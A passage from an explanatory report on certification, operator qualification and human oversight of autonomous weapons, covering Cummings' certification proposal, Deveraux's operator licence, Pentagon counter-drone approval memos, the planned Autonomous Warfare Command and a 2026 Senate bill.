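| JSP 912 and JSP 936 | They set requirements for projects | They cover training but do not license crews | The ministry itself |
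| Article 36 | No, but the review can use test results | No | The state acquiring the weapon |
| UN principles and reports | No | They recommend training | Nobody |

### Certification or control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot who co-wrote the earlier study of Patriot's 15-second veto, thinks campaigners should ask for "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control". In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" could mean launching a weapon, watching it until impact or being able to abort it, and that people do some of these jobs badly.

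One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had full control of their weapons. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller who was talking to the pilots did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors.

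Her other example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, and the reviewers did not notice. The aircrew could do little about a mistake made on the ground. Cummings concludes that for fixed targets, the most meaningful control comes when somebody approves the target.

She would therefore require two certifications. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and engineers and the military would certify that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. If a weapon could pass that test for moving targets, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. In 2019 she thought that computer vision was far from good enough and that humans had to keep the job for now. She also wanted to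 end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

The strike on the school at Minab shows both the strength and the weakness of this scheme. As far as anyone knows, the missile flew accurately, so more control over it in flight would probably have made little difference. The failure was in certifying the target, as in Belgrade. Cummings wrote that accountability for such mistakes is "quite clear", but seven months after Minab the Pentagon had still not published a finding. A target certificate also needs an expiry date, because a building's use can change after someone approves it as a target.

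Advocates of human control reply that certification cannot cover every possible attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that telling legitimate from illegitimate targets depends on context, often political, which is very hard to program. For example, a soldier may be surrendering. Sparrow accepts that machines could recognise surrender in some kinds of warfare, and that in certain roles the question rarely arises.

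A hypothetical calculation shows how a properly certified weapon can turn out worse than a person. Suppose that the weapon makes mistakes in 1% of ordinary situations and 40% of unusual ones, while people make mistakes in 4% and 8%. If a fraction *u* of situations is unusual, the overall error rates are

weapon: 1% × (1 − *u*) + 40% × *u*
people: 4% × (1 − *u*) + 8% × *u*.

In a test where 2% of situations are unusual, the weapon is wrong about 1.8% of the time and people about 4.1%, so the weapon passes easily. In a war where 10% are unusual, the weapon is wrong 4.9% of the time and people 4.4%. The weapon is wrong more often than people once unusual situations exceed about 8.6% of the total. Nobody can know before a war how many situations will be unusual, and the enemy will try to increase the number.

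Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for each kind of situation, so a commander can see where the weapon performs poorly. They still cannot report on situations nobody thought of. Cummings herself writes that engineers do not know how to test learning systems for all their possible errors.

But the same objection applies to people. Crews also train for situations that somebody thought of, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had never practised for a friendly jet that looked like a missile. Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person has time and information that the designers and testers did not have. A naval captain who can radio the carrier about a doubtful track has both. But when a Patriot operator has only 15 seconds and one red symbol, requiring approval would mainly provide someone to blame. Protection then has to come from the design, tests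 with crews, and the decision about when to use automatic mode.

The two sides are also less opposed than they sound, because both need tests. Campaigners need them to show that human control is meaningful, since otherwise pressing any button could count as control. Cummings needs tests with human crews to define "better than people". A weapon could outperform a tired crew with a bad display and still do worse than the same crew with a good display.

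### A licence for the operator

Deveraux makes certification one of four pillars in his proposed rules for using autonomous weapons, alongside authority, restrictions and accountability. These are his own views, not Army policy. He thinks Directive 3000.09 is fairly clear about developing such weapons but too vague about using them, and he notes that it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times.

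He would make one organisation, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, responsible for doctrine and training. Operators would have to earn a formal qualification, a considerably stricter requirement than certifying that they have had training. He models it on the Army's course for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. Operators would study, then carry out simulated missions in front of evaluators, in situations complex enough to test their flexibility.

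The qualification would also carry legal and moral weight. Deveraux wants policy to state that if a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, its planning satisfies the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Commanders would then know in advance what they had to do, which the present directive does not specify. But the value of the rule would depend heavily on the quality of the course. If the course resembled the Patriot exam that soldiers called a "learners permit", a routine pass would count as proof of judgement in a situation the exam never included.

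His other pillars would limit the damage. Commanders would set boundaries in space and time, and policy might forbid attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Units would report mishaps to a shared database, as military aviators do, so that trainers could learn from them. However, he treats missile defence as teamwork between humans and machines rather than the use of autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how much of this would apply to Patriot and Aegis crews.

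Another proposal is to certify the operator and the AI system as a pair, as armed forces do with a working dog and its handler. A new handler has to learn how a particular dog behaves when it is tired or unsure, even if the dog has years of experience. Similarly, an operator who qualified with one version of the software would have to qualify again after a major update. Biggs did not list new software among the reasons for a Patriot crew to lose its certificate, and this requirement would close that gap.

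The comparison has limits. Unlike a dog, a program can change overnight, and a single update can change every copy at once, leaving a whole force without valid certificates. A service would need a short re-test for small changes, a full one for large changes, and somebody independent to decide which test each change requires. A handler can also often see that a dog is confused, whereas software may present wrong answers in exactly the same way as right ones.

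### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While these proposals would add checks on operators, the Pentagon spent the autumn of 2026 shortening approvals. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons and sensors that protect bases from drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules:

- Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
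- Approvers must use test results and clearances from other services or agencies.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, operators may start using a system under an interim approval while others finish the paperwork.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information, according to the press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is enough time to read a good test report, but not to commission one if it is missing. The release also says that the memorandum leaves the existing rules on using these weapons unchanged.

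Services gain little by repeating each other's tests of equipment, such as whether an interceptor can be stored safely, but results that depend on the crew do not transfer so easily. If guards at an air base rarely mistook friendly drones for hostile ones after three weeks of training, an Army post that trains its guards for three days cannot expect the same result, even with the same system used in the same way. A difference in training should count as a material change, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether it does.

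Under the memorandum, buying, testing or delivering a system counts as success only if people can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training, staff and permissions. This is close to treating the crew as part of the system. Unlike the rules about speed, however, it is a general principle with no deadline.

Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November with small changes, mainly to how lawyers pass on completed reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This is reasonable, because a base that waits months for a defence is exposed to attack, and safety reviewers may never see that danger. But the record would be one-sided, and would make a system that fires too readily look good, unless someone kept an equally careful list of friendly drones and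 aircraft attacked by quickly approved weapons.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands normally fight with equipment and people that the services provide, but Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities" as well.

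An internal Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The organisers were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

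The career fields could matter most for operators. Hawley's team identified the way soldiers moved between jobs as an obstacle to expertise on Patriot. A specialist who spends ten years with unmanned weapons has time to learn how their software fails. A job title doesn't guarantee that learning, which depends on what the services teach and how long they keep people in the same kind of work.

None of the announced milestones concerns tests with typical users, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons. But the command's extra powers could complicate the directive's division of responsibilities. At present, the services develop a weapon and certify that its operators have been trained, while combatant commanders must use it in line with its testing and their training. If the new command also acquired weapons and trained people, it might certify its own operators for its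 own operations. The directive already gives the special operations command both roles. Combining them would make an outside evaluator more important, because a commander who is eager to use a weapon has a reason not to fail its crew.

### The Senate bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in June that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend, prioritise or engage targets. The same senior officials as under the directive would review these weapons before development and fielding, but a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive.

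The bill largely keeps the exemption for weapons that defend bases and ships, but removes it where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A weapon used there would need a review to certify that it can tell military targets from civilians amid heavy clutter. A battery beside a busy civilian airport might well need the review, while a cruiser in the open sea would not.

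Some of its interface requirements go further than the directive's. Operators would receive timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs" behind a weapon's output. Such feedback could have warned Gettysburg's crew that IFF replies were unreliable, and it could show the age of each source behind a target list. The weapon would also have to record its targeting data, its logic and its operators' actions, so that investigators would have at least as much evidence as they had for Vincennes. DOT&E would maintain a central collection of incidents and failures, a large new task for an office that is now much smaller.

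The bill would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and that commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The role would go to the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who may be far from the console. The clause could therefore make a general answer for a bad system, or it could leave the operator with the same screen and 15 seconds as before.

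The provision closest to crew testing is optional. Tests "may" examine how operators respond, to make sure that they have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject the machine's recommendations, but tests "shall" confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the software to new data.
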